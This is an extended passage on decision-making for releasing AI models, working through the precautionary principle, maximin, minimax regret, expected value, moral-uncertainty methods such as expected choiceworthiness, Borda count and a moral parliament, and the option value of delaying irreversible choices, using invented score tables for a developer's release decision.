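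Hopster finds that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on one point, that the harm must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Setting the bar too low wastes resources. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) considers a rule that would protect AI systems in proportion to their chance of being sentient. Since nobody knows how to test for consciousness, one could instead base protection on whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. That is easier to determine, but many more systems might qualify, and people could waste more effort protecting systems that feel nothing. The paper concludes that the revised rule is not really an improvement.

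The ECNH offers a sensible compromise on who must prove what. Its members all agree that once there are plausible indications of serious damage, the people whose actions cause the fear must show that the damage is extremely improbable. They reject reversing the burden of proof for all actions because that would restrict freedom too much. On this view, the developer of a model that translates menus doesn't have to prove that it is safe unless testers find that it can also unlock other people's cars.

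### Three rules for one release

A developer with good reason to take precautions still has to choose between them. Suppose its new model is either harmless or dangerous, and the developer scores the results of each option as follows, counting everyone affected.

| Option | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all | +100 | −1000 |
| Vetted access first | +80 | −50 |
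| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Vetted access loses 20 points if the model is harmless, because the public has to wait. If the model is dangerous, the vetted users do 50 points of damage before they discover the danger and the developer withdraws the model. The example assumes that the vetted users always discover the danger, which no real trial can guarantee.

Under the maximin rule, the developer compares the worst result of each option and chooses the least bad. The worst results are −1000, −50 and 0, so the developer holds. Maximin requires no probabilities, and the developer only has to rank the results, not score them. But the rule ignores everything except each option's worst result. If vetted access offered a gain of 80,000 points instead of 80, the developer would still hold.

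Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits. For each state of the world, the developer calculates each option's regret, which is how far its result falls short of the best one available. If the model is harmless, the best result is 100, so the regrets are 0 for releasing to all, 20 for vetted access and 100 for holding. If it is dangerous, the best result is 0 and the regrets are 1000, 50 and 0. The developer chooses vetted access because its largest regret is 50, compared with 1000 for releasing to all and 100 for holding.

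A developer that can estimate the probability of danger, *p*, can calculate expected values instead. Releasing to all is worth 100 − 1100*p*, vetted access is worth 80 − 130*p*, and holding is worth 0. Releasing to all is best if *p* is below about 2.1%, vetted access is best from there to about 61.5%, and holding is best above that.

The developer can use these thresholds without knowing the exact probability of danger. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when people know only a range. For example, regulators should adopt a regulation that costs $100 million if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Similarly, if experts put the chance of danger between 5% and 40%, vetted access is the best option across that whole range. A range of 1% to 10% includes the lower threshold, so either choice could be wrong,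 but choosing vetted access loses about 10 points if the true figure is 1%, whereas releasing to all loses 77 points if it is 10%.

When people cannot even give a range of probabilities, Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided. With an even chance of danger, vetted access is worth 15 points and is the best option. But suppose someone splits "dangerous" into "dangerous to computer networks" and "dangerous to public health", with the same scores for each, and gives all three possibilities a one-in-three chance. Although nobody has learned anything new, the chance of danger rises to two in three, and the developer should now hold.

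Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret better expresses precaution. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the iron would also harm the animals that drink from it. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Scientists disagree about whether the iron will save the lake, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die regardless. The worst result of adding iron is −17, if the lake dies anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for adding the iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours the iron. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

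For AI releases, Chisholm and Clarke seem closer to the truth, because withholding a useful model can do serious harm. But their rule, minimax regret, can change its answer when an option nobody intended to choose is removed. If the −50 in the table becomes −90, the rule still favours vetted access, with a largest regret of 90 against 100 for holding. If the board then rules out releasing to all, which nobody intended to do anyway, the best result with a harmless model falls from 100 to 80. The largest regret of holding also falls to 80, so the rule now favours holding. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) describes the requirement that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options disappear as central to the theory of choice. A developer using minimax regret should therefore check whether the answer depends on an option it has already rejected.

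### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is reasonable under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
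4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. The first ends with either $100 or being shot, and the second with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. People who know nothing about the odds have good reason to choose the second.

Gardiner's conditions lead to a different decision from plain maximin in the release example. If the −1000 stands for a long power cut across several cities, and experts think it a realistic danger, then releasing to all has an unacceptable possible outcome. The developer gives up only 20 points by choosing vetted access instead, so the conditions support ruling out the wider release. They do not support holding the model back unless the −50 under vetted access is also unacceptable and the developer cares little about the 80 points it would forgo. Holding might be right for a model that slightly improves holiday photographs,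 but it would be much harder to defend for one that finds tumours earlier.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no downside, several rules that usually conflict will all recommend it, so the case gives little guidance about harder ones. The criticism is fair, since minimax regret also rules out releasing to all in the example. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, denying that any single decision rule can capture precaution and drawing instead on a range of practices in navigation. Gardiner's conditions are still a useful test of whether a developer may ignore everything except the worst case, though developers will seldom pass it when a model has large benefits.

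### The price of precaution

The Swiss committee also commissioned a philosopher to work out what conditions any sound precautionary rule must meet. In *Precaution and Ethics*, Munthe (2017) begins by observing that precaution has downsides, including its direct costs, the new risks it creates and the benefits people lose by waiting. He imagines a genetically modified crop that needs none of the toxins and artificial fertilisers of modern farming but might, in some plausible scenarios, damage the ecosystem badly. Planting it everywhere at once would be reckless. But researchers can always refine their evidence further, and meanwhile existing farming methods keep damaging the environment.

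Munthe finds broad agreement on several requirements for a precautionary rule. It must not be arbitrary, so a reason for caution about one technology must apply to everything that is similar in the relevant ways. A developer that delays a model because it writes convincing scam emails has to explain why it still sells last year's model, which writes them equally well. A rule must also avoid paradox, so it must be possible to follow. A ban on every action that might be dangerous fails this requirement, because carrying on as before might also be dangerous.

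Precaution should be proportionate. The existence of a risk or the prospect of a benefit is not enough on its own to decide how cautious to be, and people should achieve their chosen level of caution while giving up as little as possible. Munthe also thinks that a technology's age should not count for or against it, although long use may have produced better evidence. People should compare each option with the alternatives, including what they lose by choosing it. For example, a model that makes a few errors when sorting emergency calls should be compared with the tired dispatchers who sort them now.

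These requirements leave open how much more a harm should count than a benefit of the same size. Munthe points out that an even bet to win or lose €1 has the same expected value as an even bet to win or lose €10,000, yet most people see a big difference between them. He would therefore let possible harms count for more than possible benefits, at least when the stakes are high. If the developer in the example counted harms double, vetted access would become the best option at a 1.0% chance of danger instead of 2.1%, and holding would become best at 44.4% instead of 61.5%.

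The ECNH adds in its own report that precaution need not mean a ban. When scientists feared that the first astronauts to land on the Moon might bring back dangerous microbes, the authorities allowed the landing and quarantined the astronauts afterwards. Where knowledge is missing, the committee prefers a temporary ban, or one limited to certain places or uses, to a permanent ban. It also recommends learning step by step, because gathering information exposes people to risk as well. For AI, this supports giving vetted users access rather than withholding a model indefinitely, as long as that first step is acceptably safe.

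### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known criticism, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A strong version requires people to avoid whatever might cause serious harm, but the precaution itself might cause such harm. Steel discusses giving patients antibiotics before surgery. The drugs guard against infection, but excessive use helps resistant bacteria evolve.

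Holding looked safe in the release example only because it scored 0 in both columns. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model without safeguards. If such models are dangerous, holding now scores −60, because the rival's customers do damage that the developer did nothing to prevent. Suppose vetted access still scores −50, because the vetted users repair the most exposed systems before the rival's release. The worst results are now −1000, −50 and −60, so maximin selects vetted access instead of holding. Vetted access now scores higher than holding whether the model is harmless or dangerous, so no sensible rule would select holding.

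The example answers one form of Sunstein's objection, that a precautionary rule forbids every option. A rule against any option with a possible loss would have ruled out all three, but maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, so it still selected one. A related weakness is that a small change in one uncertain score can change which option maximin selects. If holding led to −49 instead of −60, maximin would favour holding again.

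Steel rejects most of the replies he considers on behalf of stronger versions of the precautionary principle. Ignoring very improbable harms does not help when the harm from the precaution is probable enough to count. Nor can people simply declare one danger the relevant one, because doctors, for example, have no good reason to ignore resistant bacteria. His own solution relies on proportionality, which has two tests. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the least burdensome precaution that passes the first test.

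The rule "If an option could plausibly cause serious harm, hold the model" fails Steel's consistency test when the careless rival is about to release, because holding could then plausibly cause serious harm too. The developer might replace it with "If an option could plausibly cause a catastrophe, choose one that could not." If only the −1000 outcome counts as a catastrophe, this rule allows both vetted access and holding. Vetted access is more efficient because it does better than holding whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Without the rival, the choice is less clear because holding does worse than vetted access if the model is harmless and better if it is dangerous. Steel's tests exclude bad rules, but the developer still has to estimate how bad each option's outcomes would be.

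### Peterson's incoherence argument

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a more abstract objection. He proves two theorems which, he argues, show that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem considers the second theorem the more powerful. It combines four requirements:

1. If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one of them is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other, provided that the chances are not negligible.
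2. If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
3. People should not prefer one act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
4. People can rank all their options without going round in circles.

Peterson proves that these four requirements contradict each other. The main conflict is between precaution in the first and trade-offs in the second. Suppose one plan for releasing a medical model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 2% chance, but the second is much more likely to lead to a cure instead of a mild improvement. If the extra percentage point counts as a sufficient difference, the first requirement rules out the second plan however likely a cure is. Someone who accepts trade-offs will think a high enough chance of a cure could make up for the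 added danger. Peterson keeps the trade-offs and gives up precaution as a rule for choosing actions.

Boyer-Kassem replies that the theorem does not cover cases of ignorance, because it assumes that people can list the possible outcomes. He adds that its second requirement assumes fatal and ordinary outcomes are comparable, which many defenders of precaution deny. He also thinks the first requirement misrepresents the principle, and notes that it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Steel adds that when people can judge likelihood only roughly, any exact claim about what compensates for what is arbitrary.

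Stewart answers most of these replies by proving a similar result from much weaker assumptions. People need not compare all outcomes or find an exact balance. His version assumes only that there is one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes, where a person would accept the act more likely to end in catastrophe. This assumption is hard to reject, because a developer that has ever accepted a slightly greater chance of disaster for a far more useful model has made this kind of choice. As for ignorance, Stewart allows the list of outcomes to be provisional and vague, but doubts that the principle has any interesting use without such a list.

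Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution afterwards. The developer keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability it considers reasonable, then uses a precautionary rule to choose among the remaining options. In the original table, suppose the developer thinks the chance of danger is between 1% and 10%. Releasing to all is best at 1% and vetted access is best at 10%, so both remain. Holding is eliminated because it is never best in that range. If the precautionary rule is maximin, the developer then chooses vetted access. If the reasonable range ran from 1% to 70%, all three options would remain and the developer would hold.

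This procedure is better than plain maximin for most releases because a far-fetched worst case cannot decide the outcome alone. But the result depends heavily on the range, which a nervous or impatient developer can adjust to get the answer it wants. Peterson's fallback has a similar problem. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he would treat precaution as a rule about what to believe, preferring false alarms to missed dangers and considering all expert views. A developer could apply this by treating a worrying test result as true until someone explains it away, but it would still need to decide how worrying a result must be to count.

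### What to write down first

A developer can easily abuse any of these rules by choosing one after seeing the results. With the same table, it could cite maximin to justify holding the model, minimax regret to justify vetted access, or a 1% estimate of danger to justify releasing to all. Outsiders could not easily detect this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved the problem of how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for others to compare them. Until they can, a decision-maker should at least record three things before using any rule.

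A developer first has to decide which harms count, and to whom. If it counts only harm to its customers, its table of scores will be very different from one that also counts harm to the patients of a hospital that its customers attack. Testers can look for a harm as specific as "someone without training uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers for more than a day", but "misuse" is too vague. People may still disagree about how many points such a shutdown deserves, but they will be scoring the same event.

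The decision-maker also needs an evidence threshold, which sets out what result would make a harm plausible enough to act on and what later result would remove the concern. Evidence can meet this threshold before anyone is harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) as evidence alongside observed harms. In the hospital case, the developer might decide to act if two of ten novices working with the model take control of a test copy of a hospital's network, and to drop the concern if none of fifty succeeds after engineers have improved the safeguards.

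Finally, the record should include the expected loss from delay, preferably as an amount per month, and a date for reviewing it. This should cover the patients, customers and defenders who go without the model, and what rivals are likely to do in the meantime. In the example, the delay from starting with vetted users meant a loss of 20 points. If the loss were 60 points, vetted access would become the best option only when the chance of danger reached about 5.9%. Munthe's point about the crop also applies here, because a developer that never records what is lost by waiting can always find a reason to wait for one more test.

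## Choosing when moral standards are unsettled

The scores in the last section's release example depend on someone's decision about how much each result matters. As in the companion trial, more evidence about a model's effects may not settle how much each result should matter.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how people should act when they have some confidence in several moral views and must decide before the debate is settled. They think most people should be uncertain in this way about contested questions, because ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree, and people are overconfident. In psychological studies, subjects who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

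### The standards in dispute

Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in software and can also exploit them. At least six standards bear on who should get it:

- Total benefit: how much everyone gains and loses together, including the flaws that hospitals repair and the break-ins that criminals manage.
- Risk without consent: whether patients should bear the danger of a break-in that they never agreed to, however much other people gain.
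- Equal access: whether large banks may have the model while a village credit union running the same software waits.
- Human skill and independence: whether it matters that junior engineers stop learning to find flaws themselves, or that hospitals come to rely on one supplier.
- Future people: how far to weigh those not yet born, who may gain most from faster research and lose most from a lasting catastrophe.
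- The AI system's own interests, if it has any, and how much they should count against people's.

Most people hold more than one of these standards, and the standards overlap. If engineers regret losing a skill, their regret already counts in the total benefit. The loss is a separate consideration only for someone who thinks it matters even if no engineer minds. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this because a "theory" in their framework can be a single consideration, such as whether killing is worse than letting die, or a complete system of ethics.

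### Three views of one release

An invented example with three of these standards shows how the main methods work. The developer assigns each standard a credence, its degree of confidence that the standard is right. The scores represent choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons each standard gives for choosing an option. Full release here means immediate general access.

| View | Credence | Full release | Vetted access | Holding |
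|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Consent | 0.3 | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Equal access | 0.2 | 40 | −30 | 0 |

On the welfare view, full release is only slightly better than release to vetted users, because vetted users would make most of the important repairs. On the consent view, exposing patients is strongly objectionable. On the equal-access view, releasing the model to everyone is best, and releasing it to nobody is better than releasing it only to a select few.

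Holding has a score of 0 only because it is the baseline. Adding 500 to all three of a view's scores would not change any decision, because every option would rise by the same amount.

Vetted access ranks first under none of the views in the table and last under one, though developers often present it as a cautious compromise that everyone can accept. If the approved banks repair their systems and the credit union cannot, thieves have good reason to target the credit union. A developer that chooses vetted access has judged that this unfairness to the credit union matters less than the patients' safety and the repairs, and should be able to explain why.

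The simplest method is to follow the most credible moral view, but the result can depend on how the views are grouped. Here the welfare view is the most credible, so the developer releases the model to everyone. Suppose the developer then notices that "welfare" covers two theories, one that counts everyone's gains equally and one that gives extra weight to the worst off, and divides its credence evenly between them. Each theory now has a credence of 0.25, so the consent view, at 0.3, becomes the most credible and the developer holds the model back, even though both welfare theories still recommend full release.

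Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, count two theories as one only if a person is certain that they will never disagree in practice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves people with very little credence in any single theory. Someone might give 2% credence to utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total welfare, and 1% to each of 98 versions of a theory that favours the worst off. That person would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions forbid what it recommends.

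Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the labelling problem. Full release is best on views with a combined credence of 0.7, so it wins again. But it would still win if its score on the consent view were −100,000, because this method doesn't account for how much is at stake.

### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill and colleagues argue for taking the stakes into account with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it would give each 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it does not count at all. Splitting the dose is certainly a little worse than giving all of it to the right patient. But giving all of it to either patient might be a terrible mistake, so splitting seems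 the sensible choice.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness favours splitting the dose. This method multiplies an option's score under each view by the credence in that view, then adds the results. Splitting the dose scores 49 if the chimpanzee doesn't count and 98 if it does, an average of 73.5. Giving all of it to either patient averages 50.

Applied to the release, the method gives:

- Full release: 0.5 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 8
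- Vetted access: 0.5 × 50 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 16
- Holding: 0

The developer chooses vetted access, for much the same reason that Susan splits the dose.

Expected value is also the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. They imagine a diner who wonders whether chickens are persons. The diner may not know whether the doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, the diner would have to work out which kind it was before ordering, which seems absurd.

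### Views with no common scale

The calculation assumes that a point on the consent view matters as much as a point on the welfare view, but neither view guarantees this. Multiplying all the consent view's scores by ten preserves their order and proportions. But full release then scores −262 and vetted access −11, so the developer holds.

Vetted access remains the best option if the multiplier between the two scales is anywhere from about 0.7 to 6.3. Below that range the developer should release the model to everyone, and above it should hold the model back. A decision-maker who cannot say exactly how the scales compare may still be confident that the multiplier is nearer 2 than 10.

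Sometimes even a rough comparison between moral theories is hard to justify. Two theories may agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that this agreement doesn't always give a consistent exchange rate between them. They compare utilitarianism with a theory on which a life's value is the square root of its length in good years. Suppose a drug gives each of two 16-year-olds nine more years. Saving the second person adds nine units on the utilitarian theory and one on the other (√25 − √16), so the exchange rate would be nine to one. If the two people are 64, the same method gives a rate roughly twice as high. Several philosophers have thought the problem of comparing theories defeats any attempt to hedge between them. James Hudson concluded that such hedging is impossible, and Edward Gracely that people should simply act on the theory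 they find most likely.

MacAskill and colleagues think that it is sometimes still possible to compare how much is at stake under different moral theories, and that a person's reasons for doubt can help with the comparison. Suppose someone who has always put family first begins to take strangers' welfare just as seriously. If they are moved by how arbitrary it is which family a person has, the natural result is to raise the value they place on strangers to the level of family. If they are drawn to a simpler theory, the natural result is to lower the value they place on family to the level of strangers. The two resulting theories rank every option alike, but far more is at stake under the first. A developer could likewise ask how many repaired hospitals would justify exposing one patient who had not agreed. Even a rough answer would give it the beginnings of a common scale.

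If it cannot, it can still use the views' rankings. Under the Borda count, a voting method, each view gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by the credence in that view. The welfare view gives full release two points and vetted access one. The consent view gives holding two and vetted access one, and the equal-access view gives full release two and holding one. The weighted totals are 1.4 for full release and 0.8 each for vetted access and holding.

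The Borda count often favours compromises. In one of the book's cases, a judge must choose between convicting an innocent man, acquitting him and setting off a deadly riot, or ordering a retrial. The moral theory she finds most credible, at 35%, favours conviction, but the other two rank conviction last. A retrial ranks first or second on all three theories and wins easily. Vetted access does not benefit in this way because the equal-access view ranks it below holding.

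A developer can change the result of a Borda count by listing more options. Suppose it lists four versions of vetted access that differ only in the colour of the login page, and all three views rank the four in the same order. The best of them scores 3.8 and full release scores 3.5, so vetted access now wins. A reviewer should therefore ask who drew up the list before relying on the count.

Rankings also discard information. On the consent view, vetted access is nearly as good as holding and full release is far worse, but the Borda count treats the two gaps as equal. For views that have scores but no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance voting, which rescales each view's scores so that all have the same spread, then takes the weighted average. They argue that this gives each view influence in proportion to its credence. With only these three options, the results are 0.28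 for full release, 0.20 for vetted access and −0.48 for holding. They also discuss adjusting the scores across every decision a person might face, which could change the order here but which nobody could carry out in full.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) offered a different approach, initially as a metaphor that he did not think was exactly right. Each moral view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in that view, and one does what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) turns the metaphor into a procedure. The delegates can bargain before they vote, and they believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a small group can therefore lower the chance that the majority's preferred option wins, which gives the majority a reason to make concessions. In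 fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with little support cannot win by chance. Because the delegates are imaginary, the procedure can assume that they never discover this, as a real parliament soon would.

In the release example, the welfare view has 50 delegates, the consent view 30 and the equal-access view 20. Without a bargain, there is a 70% chance of full release and a 30% chance of holding the model back. The welfare delegates value that lottery at 42 and the consent delegates at −70. Both groups prefer vetted access, which they score at 50 and −10 respectively, so they agree to vote for it. It wins with 80 votes, while the equal-access delegates vote for full release. Multiplying the consent view's scores by ten would not change this bargain because each group compares only its own scores.

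The result depends on the rules. If the consent delegates voted as agreed but the welfare delegates broke their promise, the welfare delegates could expect 57 points instead of the 52 they expect from keeping it, so someone has to decide that deals are binding. Newberry and Ord admit that political theory has no accepted constitution they could borrow, and that a complete account might amount to solving the problem of ideal government.

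They also admit that a parliament with three equally credible views can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when it considers the options in pairs. A developer that holds a separate vote on each model could therefore make a series of choices that is worse, by the standards of every view, than another available series. For example, the equal-access delegates might accept vetted access for a dangerous model in return for wide access to a harmless tutoring model, but they can make that trade only if both releases are on the agenda. Putting every future decision on the agenda would solve this problem but make the procedure unusable.

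| Method | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Most credible view | Full release |
| Option most likely to be right | Full release |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Vetted access |
| Expected choiceworthiness, consent scores multiplied by ten | Holding |
| Borda count | Full release |
| Variance voting over the three options | Full release |
| Moral parliament | Vetted access |

The number of methods on each side proves little, since several have the same flaw of ignoring the stakes. Expected choiceworthiness seems the best starting point for a developer that can compare the moral views even roughly, because using it requires the developer to state the comparison openly, so others can challenge it. The moral parliament is a useful check when the result depends on one doubtful comparison.

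A developer may still be unsure which method is right, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues answer that no human is uncertain at infinitely many levels, and that anyone unsure what makes a choice rational faces the same difficulty.

### When an extreme view takes over

A moral theory that seems very unlikely to be true can still determine a decision if it treats the stakes as enormous. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost sure that he should, but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely" means infinitely, the expected value of lying is minus infinity, so maximizing expected value requires Doug to let ten people die. Similarly, a developer that gave any credence to an infinite prohibition on exposing people to risk without their consent would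 have to reject a release that did so, even if it was almost sure the release was right.

In practice the calculation would not give that answer, because the developer should also give some tiny credence to the view that withholding a life-saving tool is infinitely wrong. With infinities on both sides, no option has a defined expected value.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that giving extreme theories zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind. Their main reply to the problem these theories pose is that uncertainty about facts raises it too, for example through a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there either. This reply does little to help Doug, though it shows that the problem is not unique to moral uncertainty.

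Their more practical reply is that a Borda count can include a theory with absolute prohibitions without letting it overwhelm everything else. This applies if the theory only ranks options, without specifying how much worse one is than another, as may be the case. Variance voting also limits an extreme theory's influence, if the theory's scores are finite. Ted Lockhart's older proposal, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, is much worse at limiting that influence. Applied across all possible decisions, it could treat a lie under the absolute theory as equal in badness to forcing ten billion people to live in agony under a version of utilitarianism.

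The parliament resists extreme views because claiming higher stakes doesn't give a view more delegates. For the same reason, it can't always account for which decisions matter most under each view. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, be too timid about them, or rank options inconsistently across decisions. A developer cannot expect to avoid all three faults, but it can check whether its answer depends on a view to which it gives less than, say, 5% credence, and if so examine that view more closely. The view may be right, as was the demand to abolish slavery, which many people once thought extreme.

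### Whether moral uncertainty should matter at all

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect what people do. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that people should act as morality actually requires, whatever they believe about it. In Harman's opening case, someone is 90% sure that an act is required and that not doing it would be a minor wrong, but sees a 10% chance that doing it is deeply wrong. Harman rejects the view that this person should avoid the act because it risks the greater wrong. If people's moral beliefs could determine what they ought to do in this way, Harman argues, anyone who acted on a false moral view would be blameless, and such people are not blameless.

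MacAskill and colleagues agree that Hitler's certainty would excuse nothing. Susan's case is different because she has weighed all the evidence and arguments available to her and still cannot tell which patient should get the drug. Andrew Sepielli makes a related reply to Harman in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, arguing that what matters is how much confidence the evidence supports, not how confident a person feels.

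Brian Weatherson objects that a good person cares about patients, promises and fairness, while someone who worries about "doing the right thing" as such has made a fetish of morality. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both, and that Weatherson himself sees no fetish in avoiding an act because it might be cowardly or free riding. A developer can therefore worry that a release might be reckless towards patients or unfair to a credit union without thinking about rightness in the abstract. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, adds that a person's motives do not determine whether the norm is true.

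*Does MITE Make Right?* (2016) calls the search for a theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty "doomed to failure", partly because people can in principle discover moral facts, whereas some facts about the world may be impossible to discover. People can also work out the thousandth digit of pi, but MacAskill and colleagues note that someone who has not done so should pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is a seven. A release board that must decide before it has settled the moral question is in a similar position, because the advice to do what is actually right is sound but the board has no way to follow it.

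The critics are right that uncertainty does not excuse careless thinking. A board that gives the consent view a credence of 0.3 without hearing from anyone who holds it has not done what Susan did.

### One calculation for both kinds of uncertainty

The scores in the example already include a guess about facts. Suppose the model is either harmless or dangerous to outsiders, and the developer puts the chance of danger at 25%. The scores could come from this more detailed table, in which holding is still worth 0 in both cases.

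| View | Full release, harmless | Full release, dangerous | Vetted access, harmless | Vetted access, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 100 | −60 | 60 | 20 |
| Consent | 0 | −400 | 0 | −40 |
| Equal access | 40 | 40 | −30 | −30 |

To combine the two uncertainties, the developer first averages each view's scores over the possible facts, weighted by their probability. For full release, the average under the welfare view is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 60 = 60, as before. The developer then averages these results across the views, weighted by its credence in each. If *p* is the chance of danger, full release scores 58 − 200*p* and vetted access scores 24 − 32*p*. Full release is best when *p* is below about 20%, vetted access is best between about 20% and 75%, and holding is best above 75%.

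If the consent view's scores count ten times as much, the thresholds fall to about 3% and 17%. At the developer's estimate of 25%, the choice between vetted access and holding then depends on a moral comparison that testing cannot settle. But if further testing lowered the estimated chance of danger to 1%, full release would be best on either scale, and the decision would no longer depend on the unresolved moral dispute. A developer should therefore check whether its moral doubts could change the decision before debating them at length.

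The averaging assumes that every view treats risk in the same way. Some people who care about consent would say that exposing a patient to a 25% chance of harm is wrong, and no better than exposing them to a 30% chance. The calculation should use the score they would give, even if that score doesn't come from an average.

### Looking for a better option

All these methods choose only among the options the developer lists, so adding an option can lead to a better choice. Suppose the developer keeps vetted access but reserves free places for credit unions, small clinics and hospitals in poor countries, and provides staff to help them. This plan might score 48 on the welfare view, slightly less than the original plan because the help costs money. It might score −12 on the consent view, because a larger group is harder to check, and 10 on the equal-access view. Its expected choiceworthiness is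 22.4, compared with 16 for the original plan. It is also the best option whenever the consent multiplier is between about 0.45 and 7.2, a wider range than before, so the developer needs to know less about how the views compare.

Newberry and Ord think that expected choiceworthiness tends to overlook compromises. Suppose one plan scores 100 on one moral view and 10 on another, a second plan scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 50 on both. With equal credences, the averages are 55, 55 and 50. Changing the credences or scales would not make the compromise win, because any change that lowers one plan's average relative to the compromise raises the other's. Yet people might well prefer a plan that is tolerable on both views to one that is barely acceptable on either. Some kinds of moral parliament could choose the compromise. But delegates who cared only about their expected scores would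 prefer an even chance of each plan, which is worth 55 to both sides, so they would choose the compromise only if they also disliked the gamble itself.

Looking for a widely acceptable option makes most sense when the choice depends on the method or the scale, and when a redesign can meet the main objection from one view while giving up little that matters on the others. Free places for credit unions are one such redesign. Shortening a cancer model's trial from a year to six months might not be, if the only reason is to compromise between people who want a year and people who want no trial. If it takes a year to detect tumours the model misses, the shorter trial keeps patients waiting and still fails to protect them.

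## Deciding between waiting and a small first step

The calculations so far have treated a release as one decision, made on the evidence already available. A developer can often postpone part of that decision and learn more in the meantime, for example by holding the model for six months or by giving it to forty law firms and watching how they use it. Which is better depends on what the developer needs to find out and how much it could still undo if it found a problem.

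### Why irreversible choices need a higher bar

Two papers published in 1974 showed that planners who use ordinary cost-benefit analysis approve irreversible projects too readily. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote one, about developing natural land. The other, *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with average values make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

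The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something very valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If the two possibilities are equally likely, committing to keep the forest forever is worth 190, the average of 320 and 60. But planners who wait until they know will keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. If they compared only clearing the forest now with keeping it forever, they would clear it whenever the farmland was worth more than 190, when they should require more than 230.

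The extra 40 is the option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher treat it as a kind of tax on the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the idea against a critic. They explain that it corrects for ignoring the chance to learn, so analysts who have already allowed for that chance should not add it again. The irreversible choice can still be the better one if its benefits are large enough. For example, if the farmland is worth 300, the planners should clear the forest today.

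Publishing a model's weights is the closest equivalent to clearing the forest. It should therefore require stronger justification than hosting the model, as long as the developer would learn something from a year of hosting. The OECD points out that waiting has no benefit if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty.

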